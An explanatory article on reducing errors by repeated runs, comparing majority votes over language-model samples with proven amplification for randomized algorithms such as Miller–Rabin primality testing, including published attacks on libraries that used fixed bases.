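# Error reduction by repetition in randomized algorithms and in language models

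## Two sources of chance in a model's failure

Amplification means running an unreliable procedure several times and combining the results, so that the combined result is wrong less often than a single run. The classical example is the randomized algorithm, a program that makes some of its choices at random and can therefore return a wrong answer on an unlucky run. Large language models also use random numbers when they write a reply. To reduce errors, developers request ten or a hundred answers to one question and keep the most common one, or one that passes a test. For a randomized algorithm, a proof bounds the chance of error on every input, and repetition reduces that chance. Language models have no such proof, so how much repetition helps depends on what causes their failures.

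"This system fails 1% of the time" can mean that every input fails on 1% of runs, or that 1% of inputs fail on every run and the rest never fail. If a tester tries the system once on each of 10,000 inputs, about 100 answers will be wrong in either case, so the tester can't tell which meaning is true. A second pass over the same inputs would show the difference. In the first case, about 100 inputs fail again, but they are mostly new ones, and only about one input fails both times. In the second case, the same 100 inputs fail again. A majority vote over three passes would cut the failures to about 3 in 10,000 in the first case. In the second, they would stay at 100 in 10,000 no matter how many passes the tester ran.

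The *input*, x, is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question, the instructions and any worked examples. *Sampling randomness* refers to the random draws the model makes while producing one answer to a fixed input. The *per-input failure rate*, p(x), is the share of answers to x that are wrong, taken over sampling randomness alone. The *average failure rate* is the mean of p(x) over a stated distribution of inputs. An average of 0.01 can come from evenly spread failures, where p(x) = 0.01 for every x, or from concentrated failures, where p(x) = 1 on one input in a hundred and p(x) = 0 on the rest. The average also depends on the distribution, so it can rise from 1% to 5% when users start to ask harder questions, even if p(x) stays the same for every x.

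Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, build the same distinction into a statistical model of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Each prompt has its own chance of a correct answer (1 − p(x) in the notation above), and each of k samples is a separate coin flip with that chance. From n prompts with k samples each, they estimate the average score μ. The variance of that estimate is

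$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{nk}\left(\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2\right)+\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2$$

where σ² measures how much the chance of a correct answer varies from prompt to prompt. The term with k in it comes from sampling randomness and shrinks as the samples accumulate. The other term comes from differences between prompts, and extra samples leave it alone.

For the 1% system, σ² is zero if failures are spread evenly, which leaves only the sampling term. If failures are concentrated, σ² equals μ − μ², or 0.0099, and the sampling term is zero. With k = 1, however, σ² cancels, and the variance is (μ − μ²)/n in both cases. A benchmark that runs each question once therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, however many questions it contains. The problem arises even with a single prompt. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out,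 one run of one prompt can only show a failure rate of 0 or 1.

### How a language model draws an answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts the next step. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the conversion as

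$$P_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

T is the *temperature*. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become 90% and 10%, and at T = 2 about 63% and 37%. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates the draws on the more probable token, while raising it spreads them out. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a set total probability (top-p). All these settings alter the probabilities, so p(x) depends on the settings as well as the model. The user does not always control them. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value in a request.

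As T approaches zero, the draw turns into *greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the most probable token. In theory, the reply is then the same on every run, and p(x) can only be 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the effect on a set of true/false questions that the model answers in a single token. If the chance of a right answer at T = 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, then at T = 0 every question above one half is certain to be answered correctly and every question below it incorrectly. The average score stays at one half, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances range from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Greedy decoding therefore removes the sampling randomness but not the failures, because the model still answers some questions incorrectly, and now does so on every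 run.

With a single-token answer, greedy decoding returns the model's most likely answer, but with a longer chain of reasoning it may not. For example, a model might open with method A 55% of the time and method B 45% of the time. Method A leads to the answer 1 in 40% of cases, 2 in 30% and 3 in 30%, while method B always leads to 2. Greedy decoding follows method A and returns 1. Yet the model answers 2 in about 62% of its samples and 1 in only 22%, so a single greedy run cannot replace a vote over many samples here.

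Repeating a run with the same seed, like repeating a greedy run, adds nothing. A computer derives its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed with the same prompt and settings should reproduce the same draws and therefore the same reply. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that lets a user attach a seed to each request and get repeatable output even at temperatures above zero. For OpenAI's commercial service, however, *Advanced usage* describes outputs under a fixed seed only as "(mostly) deterministic".

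A cache can cause a cruder version of the same problem. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the software stores one reply per prompt and returns it whenever the prompt recurs. A hundred calls then return a hundred copies of one sample, and a vote over them is unanimous but no more reliable than a single reply. The paper proposes storing a sequence of separately drawn replies and letting the programmer specify whether a new call rereads the sequence from the start or continues to replies that no earlier call has used.

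*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the outputs of hosted models often vary a little even at temperature zero. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines that the load on a server fluctuates, which changes how many requests it processes in one batch. Batch size affects the rounding of the arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. This variation is a poor basis for amplification because it depends on the server's traffic and does not sample answers in proportion to the model's probabilities.

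### Independent draws that look correlated

Separate samples from a model are independent draws given the prompt. Each starts from the same network and the same text, uses its own random numbers and has no access to the other samples. Once x is fixed, learning that one sample was wrong does not change the probability that the next is wrong, which remains p(x). This holds even where the model always fails. If p(x) = 1, the hundredth sample was already certain to be wrong before anyone drew the other ninety-nine. Dai and colleagues note in a footnote that two independent draws can easily be identical.

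People nonetheless say that a model's repeated errors are "correlated", and they are right when runs are pooled over many inputs. Suppose a jar holds mostly fair coins and a few with two heads. If someone draws a coin at random and flips heads, a second head from that coin becomes more likely, because the first is evidence that the coin has two heads. The flips of any particular coin are still independent. Similarly, a failure on an unknown input is evidence that the input is hard. For the system whose failures are concentrated, a run on a random input has a 1% chance of failing, but after one failure, another run on the same input has a 100% chance of failing.

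Miller warns that several answers to the same question violate the assumption of independent draws. He treats the questions themselves as a random sample, so an analyst who pools five answers to each of 200 questions has less information about the average score than one who asks 1,000 different questions. The answers are dependent because they share a randomly drawn question. Once the question is fixed, they are independent, so the warning does not apply to a vote over samples, which always takes place on one fixed question.

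Shared seeds cause a different kind of dependence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, considers a tester who runs a benchmark repeatedly, using the same seed for every question in a pass. The sampler then uses the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favours the letter "B" at some step favours it in every question whose answer letter comes at that step. Different questions therefore tend to succeed or fail on the same passes. However, each question keeps its own distribution of answers, and its samples from different passes remain independent as long as the seed changes between passes.

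Attempts are no longer independent when an earlier answer becomes part of the model's input. If a user replies "try again" in the same conversation, x now includes the first answer and that reply, so the second attempt is drawn from a different distribution.

### Votes, checkers and two kinds of error

A *majority vote* returns the answer that more than half of the samples give, or nothing if there is no such answer. A *plurality vote* returns the most frequent answer, whatever its share. *Self-consistency* is a plurality vote over chains of reasoning. The model works through the problem several times, and the vote counts only the final answers. Zhang and colleagues, who credit self-consistency to Wang and colleagues (2022), give the intuition that a hard problem usually allows several lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer.

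Such a vote converges on the *modal answer*, the answer that the model is most likely to give to that input. Voting does not guarantee that this answer is correct. When it is correct, a wrong sample is a *scattered error*, which voting can remove. A failure on an input whose modal answer is wrong is a *repeatable error*, and taking more samples makes the vote more likely to settle on that wrong answer.

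The following table uses invented replies to five real questions.

| Question | Right answer | Eight samples | Wrong samples | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 56 | 56, 56, 56, 56, 56, 56, 56, 56 | 0 | 56, right |
| Minutes in three and a half hours | 210 | 210, 210, 180, 210, 210, 200, 210, 210 | 2 | 210, right |
| Squares of every size on a 4 × 4 board | 30 | 30, 16, 30, 17, 30, 29, 16, 25 | 5 | 30, right |
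| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball: price of the ball in cents | 5 | 10, 10, 5, 10, 10, 10, 5, 10 | 6 | 10, wrong |
| Days in February 1900 | 28 | 29, 29, 29, 29, 29, 29, 29, 29 | 8 | 29, wrong |

Of the 40 samples, 21 (52.5%) are wrong, while the plurality vote is wrong on two of the five questions. If the most frequent answer in each row is also the modal answer, the seven wrong samples on the minutes and squares questions are scattered errors, and the vote removes them. The squares question shows that the vote can be right even when more than half the samples are wrong, because the wrong answers are split among several values. A majority vote would return no answer to this question, since 30 has only three of the eight votes. The modal answer is the one the model is most likely to give, and eight samples only estimate it. The lead of 30 is small enough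 that another eight samples might well put 16 in front.

The 14 wrong samples on the ball and February questions are repeatable errors. Voting makes no difference on the February question, but it lowers accuracy on the ball question, where a single sample has about a one in four chance of being right and a vote over many samples has almost no chance.

The table also shows the apparent correlation. A sample picked at random from the 40 is wrong with probability 52.5%. If that sample is wrong, another sample from the same row is wrong about 73% of the time. This difference comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard rows.

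*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in statistical terms. It splits a model's error on a question into bias, the tendency to choose one particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to choose inconsistently among the options. Bias roughly corresponds to repeatable error and variance to scattered error, but a single question can have both bias and variance, whereas classifying by the modal answer puts all the failures on a question into one class. On two benchmarks, the paper also changes the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so the variance there includes the effect of changes to the input as well as sampling randomness.

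A *checker* can select a correct answer even when it is not the modal one. The checker may be a test, a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a formal proof), some other program or a second model. It accepts or rejects each proposed answer separately, so one correct sample is enough. The relevant quantity is *coverage*, or pass@k, the share of inputs on which at least one of k samples is correct. In the table, coverage at eight samples is four out of five. A checker that adds the two prices and compares them would reject 10 and accept 5, correcting the vote's error on that question. None of the eight answers for February 1900 is correct, so even a perfect checker could only reject them all, which would tell the user that the question is still open.

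## Proofs that repetition works for randomized algorithms

### The class BPP

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computation needs. Much of it deals with yes-or-no problems, such as whether a given number is prime. A randomized algorithm A for such a problem reads the input x and a string r of coin flips, then answers yes or no. Together, x and r determine the answer, so all the randomness comes from r.

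*BPP*, short for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time, is the class of problems for which some algorithm A always finishes within a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input and satisfies

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \Pr_r[A(x,r)\neq L(x)]\le \tfrac13$$

where L(x) is the right answer. In other words, p(x) ≤ 1/3 for every x. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, point out that the probability covers only the random choices the algorithm makes. BPP is therefore a guarantee about the worst input, just like the guarantee for an ordinary program without coins.

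The order of the two parts matters. If the definition only limited errors to a third of randomly chosen inputs, a program that calls every number composite would count as a primality test. About one in 700 numbers of up to 1,024 bits is prime, so the program's average failure rate on them would be about 0.14%. But it would be wrong about every prime on every run, so repeating it would not help. Michael Rabin, a pioneer of randomized computation, put the randomness into the algorithm instead of the choice of inputs. In 1976 he wrote, "We do not assume anything about the distribution of the instances", a line that Arora and Barak quote at the start of their chapter on the subject.

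### The majority-vote bound

Suppose an algorithm answers correctly with probability q = 1/2 + g on some input, where g is its margin over a coin flip. We run it k times with independent random bits, for an odd k, and return the majority answer. This answer is wrong only if fewer than half of the runs are right.

Take one particular sequence of outcomes with i right answers and k − i wrong ones. Because the runs are independent, its probability is the product of the separate probabilities, qⁱ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ. If i is below k/2, this product is at most (q(1 − q))^(k/2), since q is larger than 1 − q and the sequence has more of the smaller factor. There are at most 2ᵏ such sequences, so

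$$\Pr[\text{majority wrong}]\le 2^k\,(q(1-q))^{k/2}=(1-4g^2)^{k/2}\le e^{-2kg^2}$$

The last step uses the inequality 1 − y ≤ e⁻ʸ. If the algorithm does better than q on some input, the vote is also more accurate.

The same bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a sum of independent variables with values between 0 and 1 falls far from its expected value (Bun, 2023, *Lecture Notes 16*). The expected number of right answers is k/2 + kg, so the majority is wrong only if the actual number falls short of this by at least kg. This proof is slightly more general because the runs may have different chances of success, as long as they are independent and those chances average at least 1/2 + g.

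For an error of 1/3, g is 1/6 and the bound becomes exp(−k/18). With three runs, the probability that all three are wrong is 1/27 and the probability that exactly two are wrong is 6/27, so the majority is wrong with probability 7/27.

| Runs | Exact chance of a wrong majority | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.946 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.846 |
| 11 | 0.122 | 0.543 |
| 101 | 0.0003 | 0.0037 |
| 249 | 0.00000003 | 0.00000098 |

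The bound is loose for a handful of runs. It falls to one in a million at about 250 runs, while the exact error probability reaches that level a little before 200. A best-of-three vote is only modestly better than a single run unless the error was already small.

The number of runs grows as 1/g², so an algorithm that is right 51% of the time needs about 69,000 runs before the bound falls to one in a million. Arora and Barak prove that even if the margin shrinks as the inputs get longer, for example as 1/n or 1/n² for inputs of n bits, a polynomial number of runs will still push the error below 2⁻ⁿ. The 1/3 in the definition of BPP is therefore arbitrary. The class PP, however, requires only that the right answer be more likely than the wrong one, so the margin may shrink exponentially, to as little as 2⁻ⁿ, and the vote would then need on the order of 4ⁿ runs.

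### One-sided error

Some algorithms can err in only one direction. The class *RP* contains the problems for which some polynomial-time algorithm never answers yes when the right answer is no, and answers yes with probability at least 1/2 when the right answer is yes. If we run such an algorithm k times independently and answer yes if any run does, the combined answer is wrong only when the right answer is yes and all k runs answer no. This has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million for k = 20.

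The chance of success on one run can be far below half because this method doesn't require a majority. If each run has a 1% chance of finding the yes, 1,375 runs reduce the chance of missing it to one in a million. A majority vote over the same runs would almost certainly return no.

Arora and Barak give the example of testing whether two algebraic formulas are equal. Multiplying the formulas out can produce exponentially many terms, so the randomized method subtracts one from the other and substitutes random numbers for the variables. A nonzero result proves that the formulas differ. They may still differ if the result is zero, but the Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero with probability at most d/|S| when each variable's value is drawn at random from a set S. If the set is ten times as large as the degree, the probability of error is at most 1/10.

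The numbers in the calculation can become too long to write down, so the algorithm keeps only their remainders after division by a random number. For a formula built from m operations, the proof guarantees only that a nonzero result leaves a nonzero remainder with probability at least 1/(10m). This bound is tiny for a large formula, but a single nonzero remainder proves that the result is nonzero, so repeating the step a number of times proportional to m raises the probability of detecting a nonzero result to at least 9/10. Similarly, if a checker never accepts a wrong answer, any sample it accepts from a language model must be correct.

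### The Miller–Rabin test

Primality testing shows why the bound has to hold on every input. Fermat's little theorem states that if n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The Fermat test picks a random *base* a between 1 and n − 1 and computes this remainder. Any remainder other than 1 proves that n is composite.

The Fermat test works well for most composites, but *Carmichael numbers* pass it for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a Carmichael number has three prime factors of a hundred digits each, a random base will almost never share a factor with it, so the number passes essentially every time. Running the test a million times on such a number is no better than running it once, even though each run chooses its base independently.

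The Miller–Rabin test also checks the intermediate steps of this calculation. For an odd n, it writes n − 1 as 2ᵉd with d odd, computes the remainder of aᵈ modulo n, and squares it repeatedly to get the remainders of a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on up to aⁿ⁻¹. If n is prime, the last remainder is 1, and the only remainders whose square is 1 modulo n are 1 and n − 1. The sequence for a prime therefore either begins with 1 or contains n − 1 somewhere before the end. The test accepts n if either condition holds and otherwise declares it composite, so it accepts every prime with every base a.

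The number n = 2047 is composite, since it equals 23 × 89, and n − 1 = 2 × 1023. With base 2, 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2047. Since 1023 is a multiple of 11, 2¹⁰²³ also leaves remainder 1, so 2047 passes the test. With base 3, 3¹⁰²³ leaves remainder 1565, which is neither 1 nor 2046, so 2047 fails. It passes for 242 of the 2,046 possible bases, or about 12%.

Monier and Rabin proved that no odd composite passes the Miller–Rabin test for more than a quarter of the bases. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) uses this theorem throughout its study of cryptographic software. It implies that the probability that a given odd composite passes for k random bases is at most 4⁻ᵏ. Ten bases bring this bound below one in a million, and 40 bring it to 2⁻⁸⁰, a common target in cryptography. Some composites come close to the limit of one quarter. If x is odd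 and both 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are prime, their product, when large, passes for nearly a quarter of all bases.

Most composites pass for far fewer bases. Software that generates its own primes by drawing random numbers can therefore test very few bases and still rarely accept a composite. Albrecht and colleagues found that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, relied on this by default. It tried only two random bases for numbers of 1,300 bits or more, and its documentation gave an error below 2⁻⁸⁰. That figure is an average failure rate over random numbers. When someone else supplies the number, the relevant quantity is p(n) for that number, which was 1/16 for a 2,048-bit product of the form above. OpenSSL's random choices were sound, so more runs would have fixed the problem.

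### Bases fixed in advance

If a programmer picks the bases once and uses them for every number, the test becomes deterministic, so each composite either always passes or always fails. For example, 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 is the product of three primes, yet it passes the test with each of the eleven primes from 2 to 31 as the base. Repeating those eleven tests gives the same result. A single random base would show that this number is composite with probability at least 3/4.

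In 1995 François Arnault published a method for building numbers like this, composites that pass for any chosen list of prime bases, and Albrecht and colleagues describe how it works. The method finds a prime p₁ such that p₂ = k₂(p₁ − 1) + 1 and p₃ = k₃(p₁ − 1) + 1 are also prime, for suitable multipliers k₂ and k₃, and multiplies the three together. (The nineteen-digit number above has this shape, with multipliers 5 and 229.) The product must be a Carmichael number, and every base a on the list must be a non-square modulo each of the three primes, meaning that no square leaves remainder a when divided by that prime.

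Whether a is a non-square modulo p depends only on the remainder of p after division by 4a. Each base therefore gives a condition on the remainder of p₁, and the Chinese remainder theorem combines these conditions into one. A computer then tries values of p₁ that meet this condition until all three factors are prime. To see why the product n passes, suppose each prime leaves remainder 3 after division by 4. A non-square a satisfies a^((p−1)/2) = −1 modulo each prime p, and this forces a^((n−1)/2) = −1 modulo n. For such an n, this is the first value that Miller–Rabin computes, and n passes if the value is −1.

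Albrecht and colleagues used this method and variations on it against real libraries.

| Library | How it chose its bases | Composite that always passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptlib | The first primes in order, at most 100 | 2,329 bits |
| LibTomMath | The first primes in order, at most 256 | 7,023 bits |
| JSBN | Pseudorandomly from the primes below 1,000 | 4,279 bits |
| Mini-GMP | Values of x² + x + 41 for x = 0, 1, 2, … | 2,960 bits, for up to 101 bases |
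| GNU GMP | From a random number generator that restarted in the same state | 1,024 bits, for up to 15 bases |

JSBN did vary its bases from run to run, but it drew them only from the 168 primes below 1,000. The constructed composite passes for all of these primes, so it would pass no matter which ones the library drew or how many. The bound of one quarter applies to a base drawn from the whole range up to n − 1, not to one drawn from a short list.

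GNU GMP drew its bases from the whole range, but always used the same ones for a given n. The researchers could therefore generate candidates of a favourable form and run the library's test on each until one passed, which took 33,885 core-hours. Such a search is futile against a library that draws fresh bases each time, because passing 15 random bases once does not improve a number's chance of passing 15 new ones.

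These failures matter for the Diffie–Hellman method, which two parties can use to agree on a secret key and which relies on large primes. If an attacker supplies a disguised composite instead of a prime, the key can become easy to compute. OpenSSL was not vulnerable to this attack because it accepted only primes of a special form that the researchers could not imitate. They advised other libraries to use unpredictable bases and set the number of runs by the worst-case bound, or to switch to the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin run, with base 2, with a different kind of test called a Lucas test. Nobody has proved that Baillie–PSW works for all inputs, and a heuristic argument by Carl Pomerance suggests that infinitely many composites pass it, but nobody has found one. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson later designed a test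 whose guarantee covers all inputs without requiring the programmer to choose any settings.

Researchers are still looking for composites that pass primality tests for fixed sets of bases. The 2026 paper *Ours goes to 211* describes a composite that passes the older Solovay–Strassen test for every base up to 211.

 

That range contains 47 primes. A composite passes Solovay–Strassen for at most half of the possible bases, so this number would pass for all of 47 random bases with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁷.

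### One random string for every input

In 1978 Leonard Adleman proved that for any problem in BPP and any input length, there is a single string of coin flips that gives the right answer on every input of that length. This result seems to conflict with these attacks.

A table can have a row for each input of n bits and a column for each possible coin string, with a mark in each cell where the string gives the wrong answer on the input. The BPP condition limits the marks to a third of the cells in each row, so every column could still have a mark. If the algorithm instead takes a majority vote over k runs, each column holds the coins for all k runs. For n = 100, the bound exp(−k/18) falls below 2⁻¹⁰¹ at k = 1,261, so less than a 2⁻¹⁰¹ share of the cells in each row have marks. There are 2¹⁰⁰ rows, so the table has fewer marks than half the number of columns. More than half of the columns therefore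 have no marks, and any of their strings gives the right answer on every 100-bit input.

With a single run, most random strings work for any given input, but after enough runs, most strings work for every input of a given length at once. A program with one of these strings built in needs no randomness for inputs of that length. Arora and Barak call such a string *advice*, because it may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-time programs can solve with advice of polynomial length. Adleman's theorem is thus that BPP lies inside P/poly.

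The libraries in the table used too few bases for this argument and did not choose them at random from the full range. There are 2¹⁰²³ odd numbers below 2¹⁰²⁴. If a programmer draws one random string long enough to choose 522 bases, the chance that any composite among these numbers passes with all 522 is at most 2¹⁰²³ × 4⁻⁵²², or about one in two million. Even an attacker who read the string would very probably have no such composite to find. When the bases were the first 40 primes, Albrecht and colleagues could produce a 1,024-bit composite that passed with all of them.

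The proof shows that there are many good strings, but it gives no quick way to confirm that a particular string is good. Checking one directly would mean trying all 2ⁿ inputs. The proof also requires an error below 2⁻ⁿ on every input. If most random strings give the wrong answer on even one input, a majority vote increases the error on that input, and the proof fails.

### Algorithms that work on most inputs

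For many problems nobody has an algorithm with a guarantee on every input, and a good result on typical inputs is the best available. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, survey the theory of such algorithms. It pairs a problem L with a distribution D from which the inputs come. A randomized algorithm can then fail because it received a bad input or because it had bad luck with its coins, and the definitions keep the two apart. A *randomized heuristic* with failure probability δ satisfies

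$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\Big[\Pr_r[A(x,r)\neq L(x)]\ge \tfrac14\Big]\le\delta$$

The inner probability is p(x), taken over the coins. The outer one measures the share of inputs on which p(x) is 1/4 or more.

Let δ be 1%. On the other 99% of inputs the margin g is at least 1/4, so a majority vote over 111 runs errs with probability below one in a million. This lowers the bound on the average failure rate from about 26% for a single run to about 1.0001%. Further runs bring the bound closer to 1% but not below it. On the remaining 1% of inputs, the effect of voting depends on p(x). The vote nearly eliminates the error if p(x) is 0.3, but makes it nearly certain if p(x) is 0.9. The definition does not specify how the bad inputs divide between these cases, so it cannot guarantee an average failure rate below δ.

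Bogdanov and Trevisan also define a *randomized errorless heuristic*, which may answer "don't know". On every input, its chance of giving a wrong answer is at most 1/4. On all but a share δ of inputs, its chance of answering "don't know" is also below 1/4. The amplified version runs it k times and returns "don't know" if more than a third of the runs do. Otherwise, it returns the majority of the remaining answers. In that case at least two thirds of the runs gave an answer, and with high probability not many more than a quarter of all runs were wrong, so most of the answers are right. The chance of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially with k on every input. The amplified version can still fail to answer on a share of inputs as large as δ, but the user can see those failures. The definition is demanding because, on inputs the algorithm can't solve reliably, it must answer "don't know" often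 enough to keep its chance of a wrong answer at 1/4 or less.

Bogdanov and Trevisan apply Adleman's argument to errorless heuristics. With a number of runs proportional to n, a fixed string can replace the coin flips, but the same limitation remains because δ is unchanged.

Reducing δ takes a different computation. In a *heuristic scheme*, the user specifies δ, and the algorithm may take time polynomial in n/δ to meet it. HeurBPP is the class of problems, each paired with an input distribution, that have a randomized heuristic scheme, and AvgBPP is the errorless version. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still uses both classes. For some problems, an algorithm can also handle a bad input by random self-reduction, which solves the problem on random inputs and uses those answers to compute the answer for the original input.

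All these guarantees depend on the input distribution D. Two random bases per number were enough for OpenSSL as long as the numbers came from its own generator. An attacker's numbers come from a different distribution, which can give the bad inputs probability 1.

### Conditions that the proofs use

The proofs rest on a short list of assumptions, and a failure of any one of them can make extra runs worthless.

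- Every run works on the same input and uses coins that are independent of the other runs. The majority-vote proof needs this to multiply the probabilities. GNU GMP's restarted generator violated it.
- For a majority vote, the right answer has probability at least 1/2 + g on every input, for some known g above zero. Without a value for g, nobody can calculate how many runs are enough. A heuristic meets this condition only outside its bad inputs, so its guarantee also requires that the inputs come from D.
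- For the one-sided rule, one run finds a yes with some known probability above zero, and a yes is never wrong. The second part allows no exceptions. If each run gives a false yes once in 1,000 times, then 1,000 runs produce at least one about 63% of the time, and each extra run makes matters worse.
- The coins come from the distribution in the proof. JSBN's choice from 168 primes was random, but the theorem about a quarter of all bases did not apply to it.

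Separate samples from a language model meet the first condition if their seeds differ and no cache returns an old reply. The second condition is harder to meet, because no theorem gives the bound for a language model on a new prompt, as one does for Miller–Rabin before anyone runs the test. Even near-unanimous samples can't replace such a theorem, because the most common answer may be wrong.

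## What repetition does when the failure rate differs between inputs

For every problem in BPP, some algorithm has a failure rate p(x) of at most 1/3 on every input, so voting over repeated runs always helps. A language model's p(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the effect of repetition depends on how p(x) varies across inputs. Two models with the same average failure rate can therefore gain very different amounts from repetition.

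### The limit of a majority vote

Take questions with only two possible answers, such as yes and no, and an odd number k of samples. If p is the failure rate on some input, the majority is wrong on that input with probability

$$M_k(p)=\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

For three samples this is 3p² − 2p³. When p is below one half, the majority-vote bound shows that M_k(p) falls to 0 as k grows. When p is above one half, the wrong answer has the margin, and the same bound with the two answers swapped shows that M_k(p) rises to 1. If the two answers are equally likely, the vote remains a coin flip however large it is, a case that *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes in its proof. The average error over all inputs therefore tends to

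$$\Pr_x\!\left[p(x)>\tfrac12\right]+\tfrac12\Pr_x\!\left[p(x)=\tfrac12\right]$$

The average failure rate does not appear in this limit. An input that fails on 51% of runs adds as much to the limit as one that fails every time, and an input that fails on 49% of runs adds nothing.

Three example systems each have an average failure rate of 10%. In the even system, every input fails on 10% of runs. In the concentrated system, 10% of inputs fail on every run and the rest never fail. In the mixed system, 8% of inputs fail on 90% of runs and the other 92% fail on about 3% of runs.

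| System | One sample | Three votes | Five votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0% |
| Mixed | 10% | 8.03% | 7.96% | 8% |
| Concentrated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the mixed system, a vote of three is wrong 97.2% of the time on the bad inputs and about 0.3% of the time on the others, which averages to 8.0%. A vote of three therefore gives nearly all the improvement that voting can give. With more than five samples, the error rises slowly towards 8%, because a large vote is almost never right on the bad inputs, while a single sample is right one time in ten.

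### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet considered jurors who reach their verdicts independently, each with the same probability, above one half, of being right. He concluded that a larger jury is more reliable and that its chance of a correct majority tends to 1 as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reviews this theorem and later jury theorems, and rejects the second conclusion for real groups.

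Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they hear the same witnesses. The usual fix is to assume that their votes are independent only once such common causes are fixed. The jurors must then be right more often than wrong under every possible set of common causes, even when a witness lies convincingly. Including more detail in the common causes makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that the jurors are usually right in every case. Samples from a language model are an extreme case. They are exactly independent once the input is fixed, but on some inputs the failure rate p(x) is above one half.

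Dietrich and Spiekermann proved in 2013 that majority votes can become more reliable with size even if voters are usually wrong in some cases. The condition is that, for every ε above zero, a chance of 1/2 + ε of being right is at least as common as a chance of 1/2 − ε. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right tends to the share of cases in which voters are usually right plus half the share in which they are right exactly half the time. This is the limit above, stated for success instead of failure. The condition works because a larger vote gains as much on an input with failure rate p below 1/2 as it loses on one with failure rate 1 − p, and any surplus of inputs with failure rates below 1/2 can only add to the gain. The mixed system's error can rise after five votes because the system violates this condition. A sample is right 10% of the time on 8% of its inputs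 and right exactly 90% of the time on none.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, derive a similar limit for juries. Their jurors all see the same evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority converges on the ideal interpretation. That interpretation may still be wrong, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A language model's prompt corresponds to the jury's evidence, but the model can do worse than the jury because its majority vote converges on its own most probable answer, which can be wrong even when the prompt contains everything an ideal reader would need.

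Dependence between votes does not always lower the limit. In the opinion-leader model of Boland, Proschan and Tong, each juror copies a leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose everyone's independent judgement is right 80% of the time. If jurors copy the leader 30% of the time, each is still right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% when the leader is wrong, so a large enough jury will almost certainly overrule the leader. If they copy 40% of the time, that probability falls to 48%, and the jury's chance of being right approaches the leader's 80% as the jury grows. Separate samples have no leader, but the first answer may act as one in a chat where later attempts can read it.

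### More than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, a large plurality vote can be right even if the model gives the right answer less than half the time, as the question about squares on a board showed. This happens if the model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. But if it gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, a large vote is wrong.

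In general, voting helps when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) covers a special case of this for systems that run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. If there are r possible outputs and all the wrong ones are equally likely, voting helps when a program is right with probability above 1/r. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 26% would be enough. The paper describes equally likely errors as the best case, because a conspicuous fault can lead many programs to the same wrong output, which in effect reduces the number of outputs.

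Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%.

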